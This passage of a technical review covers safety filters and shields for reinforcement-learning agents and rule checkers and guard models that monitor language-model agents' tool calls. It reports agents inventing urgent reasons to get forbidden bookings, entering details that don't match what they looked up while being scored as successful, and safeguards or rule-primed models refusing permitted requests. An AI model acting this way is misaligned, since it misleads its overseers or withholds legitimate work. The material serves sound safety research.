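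| Filter, correction weight 0.1 | 213 | 11 | 9.4 | 0.23% |
| Filter, correction weight 1 | 214 | 31 | 7.5 | 0.22% |
| Filter, correction weight 10 | 211 | 211 | 3.8 | 0.22% |
| Filter, correction weight 100 | 202 | 202 | 3.0 | 0.22% |

Adding the filter to the agent in the first row reduced its return by about a tenth and made the drone fly jerkily. The agents trained with a filter and a small correction weight flew well with the filter but could barely follow the path without it. A weight of 10 prevented this collapse in return, but those agents still broke the limits without the filter.

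The filter made each training step about five times slower, but the agent needed 2.5 times fewer steps to pass a return of 200. The few violations during training occurred because the researchers had softened the limits so that the filter could always find a solution.

They also trained agents in simulation for a real drone and flew each version five times with the filter on. The best agent trained with the filter had a return of 316, compared with 264 for one trained with neither a filter nor a penalty for violations. But an agent trained only with the penalty reached 312, so most of the benefit didn't require a filter during training.

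Hamilton and colleagues ran a larger study of agents' reliance on the filter. They trained 880 agents with either PPO or SAC, repeated each set-up ten times, and tested every final policy 100 times with the filter on and 100 times with it off. In one task, a spacecraft had to dock with another in two dimensions. Its speed limit fell as it approached, from about 0.5 metres per second at 150 metres to 0.24 at 20 metres.

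The four filters differed in how they intervened and how they checked for safety. Some switched to a backup controller at the last moment, and others made the smallest sufficient correction. Some looked up a safe set defined in advance, and others simulated what would happen if the backup controller took over. These are the results for PPO:

| Filter during training | Penalty for overrides | Docked, filter on | Docked, filter off | Steps in violation, filter off |
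| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Backup controller, set defined in advance | No | 85% | 83% | 155 of 230 |
| Backup controller, set defined in advance | Yes | 88% | 89% | 1 of 703 |
| Backup controller, simulation | No | 92% | 34% | 148 of 176 |
| Backup controller, simulation | Yes | 73% | 46% | 148 of 415 |
| Smallest correction, set defined in advance | No | 96% | 23% | 127 of 137 |
| Smallest correction, set defined in advance | Yes | 93% | 80% | 153 of 391 |
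| Smallest correction, simulation | No | 96% | 19% | 115 of 124 |
| Smallest correction, simulation | Yes | 95% | 77% | 156 of 364 |

Success rates can hide an agent's reliance on the filter. Without it, the agents in the first row docked almost as often but broke the speed limit on about two-thirds of their steps.

The penalty eliminated nearly all violations for only one of the four filters, possibly because it was too small. Each override subtracted 0.001 from the reward, while a successful docking added 1. With the smallest-correction filters, agents that received the penalty still triggered about 200 overrides per episode, which subtracted only about 0.2. Hamilton and colleagues didn't vary the penalty, but Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues' results suggest that a larger one would have helped.

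Some of these differences may be due to chance. Hamilton and colleagues also trained four groups of PPO agents on this task without a filter, using only a penalty for violations. The groups' training appears to have been identical, yet their success rates when tested without a filter ranged from 68% to 93%. In all four groups, the agents broke the limit on only about one step per episode. Across all the experiments, training with only a penalty was consistently among the best methods for producing agents that work without a filter, though it doesn't prevent violations while they learn.

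### What the agent learns from an override

When the filter overrides an action, the agent can learn from a record of the action it proposed, the action the filter carried out, or the proposed action with a penalty added to the reward. All three records contain the true next state.

The best choice depends on the learning algorithm. On-policy algorithms such as PPO assume that the actions in their data come from the agent's current policy. Off-policy algorithms, including DQN, TD3 and SAC, can also learn from actions that something else chose.

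Suppose a car's agent proposes accelerating 80% of the time, braking gently 10% and braking hard 10%. Accelerating is unsafe, so the filter brakes hard instead. Gentle braking earns a reward of 1 and hard braking earns 0. A basic on-policy update changes the score of each action by its share of the data times the difference between its reward and the average reward. If the data contain the proposed actions, the average reward is 0.1, and the score for accelerating changes by 0.8 × (0 − 0.1) = −0.08. The full set of changes is:

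| Recorded action | Accelerate | Brake gently | Brake hard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Proposed | −0.08 | +0.09 | −0.01 |
| Carried out | 0 | +0.09 | −0.09 |
| Proposed, with a penalty of 1 | −0.24 | +0.17 | +0.07 |

When the agent learns from the actions carried out, the whole penalty counts against hard braking, although the agent seldom chose it. The score for accelerating doesn't change, because accelerating never appears in the data.

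Recording the agent's proposed actions can instead teach it to rely on the filter. If hard braking earned 1 and gentle braking earned 0, the score for accelerating would rise by 0.08. With a penalty of 1, it would fall by 0.08.

Krasowski and colleagues tested all three records with the same five agents. These are their results for random replacement, again with the share of overridden actions in brackets:

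| Agent | Type | Proposed | Carried out | Proposed, with penalty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PPO, continuous | On-policy | −0.39 (23%) | −0.43 (86%) | −0.28 (10%) |
| PPO, discrete | On-policy | −0.13 (2%) | −0.42 (82%) | −0.11 (0%) |
| TD3 | Off-policy | −0.19 (12%) | −0.18 (7%) | −0.21 (13%) |
| SAC | Off-policy | −0.15 (5%) | −0.15 (5%) | −0.15 (5%) |
| DQN | Off-policy | −0.05 (0%) | −0.07 (1%) | −0.06 (0%) |

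Both versions of PPO did badly when they learned from the actions carried out, and the filter ended up overriding more than 80% of their proposed actions. For the off-policy agents, it made little difference which actions they learned from.

Hamilton and colleagues found the same pattern in a task where the agent had to keep a pendulum upright and the highest possible return was 1,000. After learning from the actions carried out, SAC averaged 985 with or without the filter, while PPO averaged 851 with it and 307 without it. PPO reached 988 in both cases when it learned from its own proposals instead. In the two-dimensional docking task, one filter switched to a backup controller based on a set defined in advance. With this filter, PPO agents that learned from the actions carried out never docked. The filter overrode them at practically every step.

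Hamilton and colleagues conclude that on-policy algorithms benefit more from training with a filter. Their docking results are weak evidence for this, because the rewards were chosen with PPO in mind. SAC seldom docked under any set-up, so there was little success for a filter to improve. The pendulum comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the algorithm either, because PPO used a discount factor of 0 and SAC used 0.99.

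If an off-policy agent such as a Q-learner learns only from the actions carried out, it never updates its estimate for a blocked action. When that estimate starts too high, the agent keeps proposing the action. One remedy is to store two records for each override, one with the action carried out and its true reward, and one with the proposed action and a penalty. In Krasowski and colleagues' tests, this did worse than the penalty alone when the filter used replacement. For a DQN agent with masking, Krasowski and colleagues instead change the learning rule so that the maximum over next actions includes only safe ones.

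These remedies require access to the learning code, because an ordinary agent stores the action it proposed, even if the filter carries out a different one. Choosing the replacement action can also require access to the agent's value estimates. Pranger and Könighofer let the user of their post-shield choose a fixed action such as braking, the safest available action, or the safe action that the agent values most. Only the last option requires those estimates.

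Recording the proposed action with a penalty is therefore the natural default when the agent's algorithm is unknown. It requires no access to the agent, it gave both versions of PPO their best results with random replacement, and it lowered the results of the off-policy agents by at most 0.02 compared with recording the proposal alone. The designer still has to choose the size of the penalty, and the drone experiment shows that this choice can matter a lot if someone later removes the filter.

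## Written safety rules for language-model agents

A language-model agent is a language model with a set of tools, such as a payment system or a customer database. It acts by writing tool calls, which are structured requests that a surrounding program carries out. Companies may replace the model every few months, while their rules about payments, files and private data stay the same. In their GPT-2 experiment, Omi and colleagues trained rules into the model, so a new model would need new training. A check on tool calls can stay in place, because a request to transfer $100 has much the same form whichever model writes it.

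Companies can also put the rules in the model's instructions, but models differ in how they respond. *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* (2026) reports 4,000 trials in which five models had access to a tool that deletes all files. How much the prompt and the rules affected a model's use of the tool depended strongly on the model, and three of the five used it too rarely to show any effect. In *AgentPolicyForge* (2026), giving Claude Sonnet 5 the rules cut its violation rate from 98.5% to 14.8%, but the model then refused 8.8% of permitted requests.

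### Checking a rule before each tool call

Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, present a small language for rules that a program checks while the agent is running. Each rule has a trigger, a condition and a response. This one covers money transfers:

| Part | Content |
| --- | --- |
| Trigger | The agent is about to make a transfer |
| Condition | The recipient isn't a family member |
| Response | Ask the user to confirm |

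Suppose a user asks the agent to send $100 to Bob:

1. The model proposes a transfer of $100 to Bob.
2. The program intercepts the proposal before anything happens and finds that it matches the trigger.
3. The program runs a short function that determines whether Bob is a family member. If Bob is the user's son, the condition is false and the transfer goes ahead.
4. If Bob is a new colleague, the condition is true, so the program pauses and asks the user. The transfer goes ahead if the user agrees. Otherwise the agent stops.

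The function has to tell the two Bobs apart. If it compares only first names, the colleague gets the money without confirmation. The rule depends on this function just as a state machine depends on its lava detector.

A rule can also stop the agent, carry out an action that the designer chose in advance, or tell the model about the problem and let it plan again. None of this requires access to the model's parameters, because the program only has to intercept the agent's actions. Wang and colleagues did this in LangChain, a widely used framework for building agents.

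One study tested hand-written rules on an agent given 750 risky programming instructions. The agent tried to run code 422 times, and the rules flagged 333 of these attempts. The researchers inspected the flagged programs and judged 58 harmless, so about 17% of the flags were false alarms. Most of the 89 unflagged programs came from two categories in which the agent hadn't written the flawed code.

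The rules stopped a household robot from completing any of the hazardous tasks in ten categories. Without them, the robot had completed up to 79% of the tasks in a category. The rules also reduced its success on safe tasks from 58.6% to 54.3%. But Wang and colleagues wrote their rules from descriptions of the risks in the tests. The perfect score shows that the rule language can express these rules, but it is weaker evidence that the rules would prevent dangers nobody described in advance.

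Because the rules are outside the model, any edit, including a mistaken one, takes effect for every agent at once. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) therefore recommends first running a new rule in a mode that only records what it would have done.

### Rules about the order of events

A shop might forbid its agent to look up an order until the customer has confirmed their identity. This has the same form as "no lava until you have built a bridge". Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, present Agent-C, a system for such rules. Before the agent can look up an order, their version of the rule requires an earlier call that searched for the customer by email, and it sets three conditions:

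- The search found a customer.
- That customer owns the order.
- The order exists.

A state machine with a single label for "customer identified" would not enforce the second condition, so anyone who had confirmed their own identity could see other people's orders. Agent-C avoids this by comparing the details of the two calls and checking the shop's database.

Agent-C keeps a record of every call and its result. When the model proposes a new call, a solver (a program that determines whether a set of logical conditions can all be true) checks whether the record could still be completed without breaking a rule. If it couldn't, the model has to propose something else. This is the same as checking whether a state machine can still reach an accepting state.

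Several later systems use similar rules. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) translates temporal logic into state machines and adds numerical conditions, such as a limit on the number of calls. *VIGIL* (2026) uses a solver to check rules about the whole sequence of calls. An example rule in *Soteria* (2026) lets an agent cancel a reservation only if it has already looked up that reservation.

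*MENTOR* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) presents the system most similar to the shields used in reinforcement learning. It is built for agents that follow company manuals. One manual requires the agent to check the distance before booking travel and forbids flights on routes shorter than 500 km. MENTOR expresses such rules in temporal logic and, like Alshiekh and colleagues' method, finds the unsafe tool calls by solving a game against the environment. A solver separately checks details such as the class of a plane ticket.

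### Guard models that read written policies

Some rules are hard to turn into code. A program can check whether an email address belongs to the company, but applying a rule like "don't disclose sensitive information without clear authorization" takes judgment. A guard model is a separate language model that checks a record of the agent's actions against such a rule. In this field, "policy" usually means a written set of rules, not an agent's learned way of choosing actions.

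Guard models trained on general ideas of harm are poor at checking whether an agent follows a specific written policy. *Learning Efficient Guardrails for Compliance* (2025) found that two versions of Meta's Llama Guard often classified behaviour as safe when it clearly broke such a policy. Newer guards take the policy as an input, and *AdaGuard* (2026) presents one that also names the violated rule. Its 4-billion-parameter version was right 89.3% of the time on its accompanying test set and 71.8% on another benchmark.

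These guards still need someone to give them the right policy. In *RePolicy*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter guard to find the relevant policy in a library. The guard sees the agent's record and a one-line description of each policy. It requests up to five policies, reads their full text, and gives an explanation and a verdict. In one example, an agent emails database passwords to an outside contractor without asking the user. The guard selects the policy on external messages, which requires confirmation before anyone sends passwords outside the company. It judges the agent's behaviour unsafe.

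The training data consist of more than 20,000 agent records that a language model invented, each with a matching policy, an explanation and a verdict. The library contains 30 policies with 358 clauses. A person can read and edit these policies, but the guard learns how to apply them. Jiang and colleagues don't say whether people or a language model wrote the policies.

The guard first learned to imitate 5,000 worked examples. It then trained on about 14,400 more by reinforcement learning, making 16 attempts at each and learning to favour those with higher rewards. An attempt earned 0.1 for the right format, 0.3 for selecting the right policy and 0.6 for the right verdict, so one with the right format and verdict still earned 0.7 if it selected the wrong policy. The researchers also shuffled the policies and added decoys so that the guard couldn't rely on their numbering or position.

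During reinforcement learning, the rate of correct policy selection rose from 94.4% to 98.5%. The guard rarely chose decoys, but the number of policies it requested per record also rose, from 1.9 to 3.2. The reward counted a selection as correct if the requested policies included the right one, so some of the improvement may come from requesting more policies.

Jiang and colleagues tested the guard on 7,369 records from six benchmarks. They scored it by F1 for detecting unsafe behaviour, on a scale from 0 to 100:

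| Guard | Average F1 |
| --- | --- |
| The same 4-billion-parameter model before training | 58.5 |
| AgentDoG-4B, the best other specialised guard | 79.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, the best general model | 84.2 |
| RePolicy after imitation only | 87.0 |
| RePolicy after both stages | 88.2 |

Almost all of the improvement came from imitation. Reinforcement learning added 1.2 points on average but lowered the score on one benchmark, OpenAgentSafety, from 72.2 to 62.8.

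The scores are also less impressive than they look, because 74% of the records were unsafe. A guard that labeled every record unsafe would average 79.8, slightly more than AgentDoG-4B. On OpenAgentSafety, that guard would score 79.1, more than any system in the comparison. One benchmark, AgentHazard, has no safe records, so it can't measure false alarms. RePolicy still leads when AgentHazard is excluded, averaging 85.9 on the other five benchmarks, compared with 82.3 for the next best model, GPT-5.4.

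RePolicy's training assumes that the library contains a suitable policy and that one policy is enough to judge each record, but real rules may be missing, out of date or in conflict. The tests used finished records, so they don't show whether the guard would intervene in time to prevent harm. Jiang and colleagues advise against relying on the guard alone for enforcement where the stakes are high.

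### Programs and guard models compared

Unlike a program, a guard model may give different answers to the same inputs. Anand and colleagues tested DynaGuard, a guard model from 2025, on a task where the manual didn't allow business class. It blocked the agent's first attempt to book business class in 12 runs and allowed it in two. When agents then invented an urgent reason for the booking, DynaGuard blocked this in 10 runs and allowed it in two.

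A rule can be applied consistently and still be wrong, as *ToolGuardian* (2026) points out about its own rules. If the designer left something out, the program will make the same mistake every time. For example, Wang and colleagues' rule against pouring liquids relies on a list of things that may get wet, so it blocks the robot from watering any plant that isn't on the list.

Guard models handle vague rules better than programs do because they can interpret ordinary language. *From Alignment to Access Control* (2026) recommends enforcing a rule with a program whenever the rule is concrete enough, and using language models only for the rest. *Governance by Construction for Generalist Agents* (2026) combines the two methods. Its system checks for exact keywords first. If a rule's trigger is described in ordinary language, the system measures how similar the description is to the request, and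 a language model chooses when several rules match.

Even a rule that a program checks may depend on a language model for its labels. MENTOR uses one to read the user's request and any tool results in ordinary language, and its tests compared different labelling models under the same rules. On one set of 43 tasks, Qwen3-8B as the agent succeeded in all three runs on 80% of tasks when GPT-4.1 supplied the labels, but on only 2% when Llama 3.1 did. On a set of retail tasks, the choice of labelling model made little difference.

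Both approaches produce false alarms. The 17% of AgentSpec's flagged actions that were harmless came from deliberately risky instructions, so the figure is a poor guide to ordinary use. *AgentPolicyForge* tested three general-purpose or decision models as guards, which missed between 10.5% and 16.6% of violations. Another guard blocked few permitted requests but missed more violations, and one that blocked many permitted requests still didn't have the lowest miss rate.

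Programs usually check rules faster than guard models do. AgentSpec takes 1 to 3 milliseconds to check a rule's condition, while the agents in Wang and colleagues' tests ran for 10 to 25 seconds. *Jev-Guard* (2026) presents a guard model designed for speed, which takes 58 milliseconds on average to reach a verdict and 240 if it also has to find the relevant policy. It judged safety correctly in 93.7% of cases. Larger logical checks can take longer. In Kamath and colleagues' tests with Qwen3-32B, ordinary tasks took 333 seconds on average without a safeguard, 409 with AgentSpec, 480 with Agent-C and 494 with DynaGuard.

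### The same rules with different models

Kamath and colleagues ran the same rules with five underlying models, which is the kind of test that a claim of agent-independence needs. These are the results on 115 ordinary retail tasks, where a task counts as a success only if the agent completes it without breaking a rule:

| Model | Obeyed the rules, without Agent-C | Succeeded, without Agent-C | Succeeded, with Agent-C |
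| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-8B | 23% | 11% | 42% |
| Qwen3-14B | 31% | 17% | 53% |
| Qwen3-32B | 38% | 26% | 53% |
| GPT-5 | 92% | 71% | 74% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 93% | 77% | 80% |

With Agent-C, every model followed the rules in 100% of runs, because a call can go ahead only if the solver accepts it. This result doesn't prove that the formal rules capture everything the shop intended by its written policy.

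The amount of work the agent got done varied from model to model. The three Qwen models gained far more than the other two, partly because they had broken the rules in 62% to 77% of their runs, and a run that broke the rules could not count as a success. The two strongest models already obeyed the rules on most ordinary tasks, so they had less to gain.

On 17 retail tasks in which a user tried to get something forbidden, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did what the user wanted 29% of the time without Agent-C, compared with 4% for GPT-5, even though Claude had obeyed the rules slightly more often on ordinary tasks. With Agent-C, neither model ever did what the user wanted. A company that swapped one model for the other would therefore have seen a large change in its risk without Agent-C, but no change on these tasks if it used Agent-C.

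How a safeguard reports a blocked call can still depend on the model. With an open model, Agent-C can intervene while the model is writing the call and make it rewrite only the faulty part. Providers of closed models don't give access to the probabilities this requires, so Agent-C has to prompt the model to try again. Kamath and colleagues tested both methods with Qwen3-8B on the retail tasks. The agent always obeyed the rules, but its success rate was 42% when it rewrote only the faulty part and 37% when it had to try again.

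MENTOR can either explain a blocked call to the agent in words or change the probabilities of the words the agent writes next. The second method needs more access to the model but doesn't always work better. On the set of 43 tasks, Llama 3.1 succeeded in all five runs on 9% of the tasks with explanations and 42% with changed probabilities. Qwen3-8B did better with explanations, succeeding in all five runs on 77% of the tasks, compared with 37% with changed probabilities. Developers also have to adapt the second method to each model's format for tool calls, while the explanations work with any model that can read and follow them.

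Anand and colleagues also compared safeguards on four open models. These are the success rates on 47 office tasks, such as checking and installing software:

| Safeguard | Llama 3.1 | Qwen3-8B | Gemma 4 | Qwen3.6-27B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 26% | 62% | 63% | 72% |
| DynaGuard | 20% | 34% | 39% | 51% |
| AgentSpec | 34% | 71% | 69% | 84% |
| MENTOR, with explanations | 61% | 80% | 84% | 79% |

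MENTOR helped every model, but AgentSpec did better with the strongest one. DynaGuard made every agent less successful than it was with no safeguard. This comparison didn't include RePolicy, so the result may not apply to newer guard models.

### Blocking an act and completing the task

A safeguard can prevent violations by keeping the agent from doing its tasks, since an agent that does nothing breaks no prohibition. With DynaGuard, Qwen3-32B obeyed the rules on 77% of Kamath and colleagues' retail tasks, up from 38%, but its success rate fell from 26% to 10%.

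Anand and colleagues found that agents often stall because a safeguard rejects a call without suggesting an alternative. In one airline task, DynaGuard blocked 50 calls in a row, including simple searches, because it misclassified them all as needing the user's confirmation. Correct blocks can also prevent an agent from finishing its task. In the business-class task, AgentSpec blocked the forbidden booking in 13 of 20 runs, and in five runs the agent never booked a flight.

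MENTOR deals with this by also tracking what the agent still has to do. When it blocks the business-class ticket, it suggests the same booking in economy. If the agent tries to finish before booking anything, MENTOR blocks the attempt and lists the remaining duties. In the office and airline tasks, it stopped blocking such attempts after 25 calls so that an agent with an impossible duty wouldn't run forever.

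Some of these duties are about safety. In one of the office tasks, the agent has to archive a security scan after it installs new software. An agent that skips this step has done nothing forbidden, but it has left the job unsafe. *Safe Actions Alone Do Not Ensure Safe Agents* (2026) observes that existing guard models and benchmarks mainly check for forbidden actions, which leaves out duties like this one.

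An agent can also appear to complete a task while breaking the rules. On a benchmark for registering hospital patients, agents had to look up details such as insurance status and enter them in the registration tool. The benchmark checked only the tool's output, and the tool returned the right answer whatever the agent entered. Anand and colleagues found that in 68% of the "successful" runs by Qwen3-8B without a safeguard, the agent had entered details that didn't match what it had looked up. With MENTOR's rule against such mismatches, this happened in none of the successful runs.

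## What hand design costs and how far it carries

Besides writing the rule for a hand-written safeguard, someone has to choose the labels and supply the detectors and the penalty. Omi and colleagues' method also requires someone to order the rules. A shield needs an abstract model of the environment instead of a penalty.

### What has to be redone, and when

| Part | New agent | New environment | New rule |
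| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Vocabulary of labels | Keep | Add any new hazards | Add anything the rule mentions for the first time |
| Detectors | Keep, unless they use the agent's own sensors | Usually rebuild or retest | Build only for new labels |
| Rule | Keep | Keep if the same events are dangerous | Rewrite |
| Penalty | Check | Recalculate | Check |
| Abstract model | Keep if the agent controls the same machine | Usually rebuild | Extend if it leaves out something the rule mentions |
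| Order of rules | Keep, but adjust the timing | Keep if the rules stay the same | Redo |

The penalty needs checking for each new agent because the right size depends on how the agent discounts the future and explores. Automatic methods can save some of this work. A new rule can also change the right size, since violations of it may take longer to unfold.

### An example with invented hours

Suppose a safeguard fitted to one agent in one environment takes 20 hours to build. A safeguard that is separate from the agent takes 15 hours for the rule, 30 for the labels in each environment and 2 to connect each agent. These figures are invented, but they show when separation pays:

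| Agents | Environments | Fitted safeguards | Separate safeguard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 20 hours | 47 hours |
| 3 | 1 | 60 hours | 51 hours |
| 1 | 3 | 60 hours | 107 hours |
| 5 | 3 | 300 hours | 115 hours |

With a single agent, separation never saves time, however many environments there are, because the labels alone take 30 hours for each new environment, while a complete fitted safeguard takes 20. Any savings come from attaching more agents.

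The result for five agents and three environments assumes that people build each fitted safeguard from scratch. If every safeguard after the first took only 5 hours, the fitted total would be 90 hours, less than the 115 for the separate safeguard. The result also assumes that every agent can use the same detectors. If each of the 15 combinations of agent and environment needed its own, the separate safeguard would take 475 hours. Tuning the penalty for 10 hours per combination would raise the separate safeguard's total from 115 hours to 265, removing most of its advantage.

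The example also leaves out changes to the rule. Adding a second rule that used the same labels would take 15 more hours of work on the separate safeguard, while the fitted safeguards might all need rebuilding.

### Forgotten hazards and rules that are too strict

Ma, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *AutoSpec*, measured how often expert-written rules go wrong. They took rules from Wang and colleagues' system and applied them to recorded runs of two language-model agents, one that runs code and one that controls a simulated household robot. People had labelled each run safe or unsafe. In this table, precision is the share of warnings that were right, and recall is the share of unsafe runs that the rules caught:

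| Agent | Unsafe runs caught | Unsafe runs missed | False alarms | Precision | Recall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Code | 37 | 1 | 31 | 54% | 97% |
| Household robot | 17 | 35 | 0 | 100% | 33% |

The code rules were too strict and raised false alarms, and the household rules left out most of the hazards. The false alarms may be less common in ordinary use, because Ma and colleagues designed the safe code runs to resemble the unsafe ones.

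In Wang and colleagues' own test on the same benchmark, the household rules stopped every hazardous task. The rules followed the benchmark's descriptions of the risks, but Ma and colleagues also counted a run as unsafe if the robot approached a danger zone without precautions or ignored a collision risk. The rules may have missed so much because they were based on a narrower definition of danger.

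A rule can also cover the right hazard but not check far enough ahead. *Don't do it* (Nikonova, Xue and Renz, 2022) presents rules for five video games, such as "don't move up if a car is close and directly above you". The rules reduced deaths and collisions during training in all five games, but they checked only the next move. In Ms. Pac-Man, as with the braking car, the last chance to avoid danger can come several moves before it.

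### Rules that conflict

In *Faster and Safer Training by Embedding High-Level Knowledge into Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2019) have each rule specify a set of acceptable actions. When several rules apply, the program accepts only actions that are in all of their sets. In the game Flappy Bird, where a bird flies through gaps between pipes, one rule is to flap when the bird is close to one pipe, and another is to do nothing when it is close to the other.

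When a gap is narrow enough for both rules to apply, no action satisfies both. The program then ignores the whole rule set, so the agent loses its protection when it is in danger from two sides. Zhang and colleagues don't report how often this happened. Nikonova and colleagues' method has a similar weakness, since it picks an action at random if every action breaks a rule. Pranger and Könighofer's shields handle such cases better by allowing the least risky action.

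A designer can find some conflicts between rules before training. The state machines for two rules can run side by side, with an episode acceptable only if both machines accept it. If no sequence of labels leads from the start to a point where both accept, the rules contradict each other. This check can't find conflicts that depend on the layout of the environment, such as those caused by a corridor with a different hazard on each side.

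Even a short rule can contain a mistake. For a shooting game, Zhang and colleagues describe a strategy of always moving towards the nearest enemy plane. As printed, their recommended action for an enemy on the right is to move left. This is probably a misprint, because the agent learned faster with the rules, but a program would follow the printed version.

### Learning the rule or the shield from experience

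Nikonova and colleagues call writing rules by hand "cumbersome and time-consuming", and they tried learning a rule instead. In a simple road-crossing game, they trained a logistic regression, a basic statistical classifier, to sort situations into safe and unsafe. A model predicted the result of each possible move, and the classifier judged whether that result was safe. The agent learned about as fast as one with hand-written rules.

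The classifier needs examples of unsafe situations, so some agent has to get into them first. It also takes as input a description of where the objects are, not the raw screen. The experiment was short and used only one game, whose hazards all look alike.

*Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments* removes a different piece of hand work, the abstract model. A person still writes the rule, but a program builds the model while the agent trains:

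1. It records every sequence of moves and results as a branching tree.
2. It merges points in the tree that seem to behave alike, so a crash in one place can serve as a warning about similar places.
3. It computes a shield from the merged model and the rule, and updates the shield as more experience comes in.

Merging points too readily would make the shield block safe actions, so the program requires a long matching sequence before it merges them. It also treats untried actions as safe unless evidence from a merged point suggests they are unsafe. Without this assumption the agent could never explore, but it also allows the first violation of each kind to happen.

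Across seven tasks, with 30 training runs per method on each, the learned shield led to the fewest bad training episodes on average. In a car-racing game, it reduced them by about 77% compared with training without a shield. In a small grid shared with another robot, it reduced them by only 20%, from 6,996 to 5,623.

The effect on the final policy also varied. In a taxi task, the share of safe test episodes rose from 57% to 100%, but on the shared grid it fell from 80% to 73%. The learned model can wrongly treat a useful action as dangerous, and the agent then never learns to use it. Building the shield added up to two and a half hours to training.

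The proof of safety applies only once the learned model covers everything the real environment can do, which may take unlimited experience. The researchers also removed hidden randomness from the tasks and divided continuous observations into categories for the shield, and someone would have to choose these categories again for a new environment.

### Instinct networks

Another option is to learn the whole safeguard. Grbic and Risi (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning through Meta-learned Instincts*, add a second network, the "instinct", which stays fixed while the policy learns. The action that reaches the environment is a mixture:

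m × (policy's action) + (1 − m) × (instinct's action)

The instinct outputs its own action and a number m between 0 and 1. The policy's action is weighted by m and the instinct's by 1 − m. If the policy's action is to move 0.1 towards a hazard, the instinct's is to move 0.1 away, and m is 0.2, the agent moves 0.02 − 0.08 = −0.06, which is 0.06 away from the hazard.

Grbic and Risi used an evolutionary algorithm to find the instinct and the policy's starting parameters together. In each generation, 480 candidates learned to reach four goals on a map with four forbidden zones, and the best 10% became parents of the next generation. Unlike MAML's outer step, the selection counted violations during learning as well as performance afterwards. These are the averages over 20 tests, where a goal score closer to 0 is better:

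| Set-up | Violations while learning | Goal score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Instinct with its own evolved policy | 0.05 | −3.9 |
| Evolved without an instinct | 0.03 | −11.3 |
| Evolved policy with its instinct removed | 8.6 | −8.2 |
| Instinct with a random policy | 33.4 | −13.7 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 75.9 | −13.3 |

The instinct let agents learn while staying safe. Agents evolved without one were just as safe but often failed to reach the goals. Attaching the instinct to a random policy cut violations by more than half compared with ordinary learning, but they were still hundreds of times more common than with the policy it had evolved with.

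In *Safer Reinforcement Learning through Transferable Instinct Networks*, Grbic and Risi (2021) tried to fix this by also giving the instinct the policy's proposed action as an input. They replaced evolution with two stages of ordinary training. First, a policy learns a task without hazards. They then freeze that policy, add hazards, and train an instinct to keep the policy out of them, in a simulator where collisions do no harm. The trained instinct then protects a new, randomly initialized policy while that policy learns a different task.

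In a button-pressing task, the new policy with the instinct had a median of 608 collisions over a training run of about 64,500 episodes. Policies without an instinct had far more, even when they had already practised avoiding hazards on another task. The policy with the instinct had a slightly lower task score because it moved more carefully. The new policies all used PPO and controlled the same simulated robot, so the experiment doesn't show whether the instinct would work with another learning algorithm.

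This method still needs hand design. The robot had separate sensors for hazards, which served as labels, and the researchers had to search for the right settings for the instinct's reward. The reward formula also has a flaw. When the agent is in a hazard, its progress towards the goal is multiplied by −99. Moving towards the goal then brings a large penalty, as intended, but moving away counts as negative progress and brings a large reward. The flaw probably did little harm because the frozen policy nearly always headed for the goal.

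### Rules drafted by language models

For language-model agents, another model can write the rules. Wang and colleagues gave OpenAI's o1 three example rules and a tenth of the risky cases, then tested the rules it wrote on the remaining cases, where they stopped 87% of the risky code. o1 also wrote rules for a driving system without any example cases, and those rules prevented five of eight traffic violations.

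For the household results, Wang and colleagues describe 95.56% as the share of risky cases stopped, but they also call it precision and give a recall of 70.96%. Recall is the share of risky cases stopped, so these descriptions can't all be right. If 70.96% is the true recall, the rules missed about 29% of the dangers.

The drafted rules contained the same kinds of error as hand-written ones. One did not flag heating a kettle full of wine as dangerous. Another was meant to prevent harmful spills but banned all pouring, including watering plants. A driving rule made the car stop suddenly whenever it detected an obstacle within five metres, whereas the hand-written version adjusted the car's following and overtaking distances.

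*AIR* (2026) compares both kinds of author in a system that detects harmful incidents and tries to repair the damage. Here GPT-5 drafted rules that nobody corrected before the test. These are the shares of incidents that the rules detected:

| Agent | Hand-written rules | GPT-5's rules |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Code | 95.6% | 84.6% |
| Household robot | 100% | 96.0% |
| Web browsing | 93.6% | 88.6% |

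The hand-written rules raised no false alarms on 85 safe tasks, but GPT-5's rules were not tested this way. Some of GPT-5's rules were too specific. For example, a rule about putting a metal fork in a microwave could miss other metal objects. Others proposed impossible repairs, such as restoring a deleted file. The paper concludes that people need to check GPT-5's drafts. The rules also depend on the agent, which interprets each condition and decides whether an incident has occurred.

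Human work can also shift from writing rules to writing prompts. *ActGov* (2026) uses language models to write policies that a program can enforce, but in the main experiments the researchers adjusted the prompts after seeing results on development tasks. *Sapien* (2026) goes furthest in removing people, since it generates a new policy for each user request and enforces it with a state machine, and no person writes or audits the policy. Having a separate policy for each request suits a general-purpose agent, because an action that is right for one request may be wrong for the next. But no reviewer can catch the error if the model misinterprets a request.

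### Repairing rules from recorded runs

Ma and colleagues keep the human-written rules and use a program to correct them by looking for facts that distinguish missed dangers from false alarms. In their example, a rule blocks all network calls, including harmless ones by package managers, which download software. The program adds an exception for those calls. It then finds a script that the rule missed because the script reached the network in an unusual way, and adds a second rule against reading passwords and contacting an outside computer.

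In the main test, the repaired household rules missed 3 of 52 unsafe runs and raised 4 false alarms. Ma and colleagues describe the test runs as separate from those used for the repairs, but the whole data set contains only 52 unsafe household runs. Another test is more reliable because it held back 30% of the tasks. In that test, the household rules missed about one unsafe run in nine, and one warning in five was false. The code rules missed one unsafe run in twelve and raised no false alarms.

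The repairs take seconds of computing time, but people have to label the recorded runs and program 16 to 24 yes-or-no checks for each kind of agent, such as whether a robot is carrying liquid. The repaired rules are easy to edit, which makes human review less work. Ten practitioners rated them 4.8 out of 5 for how easily they could improve them, compared with 2.7 for a language-model classifier.

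### What replaces the human hours

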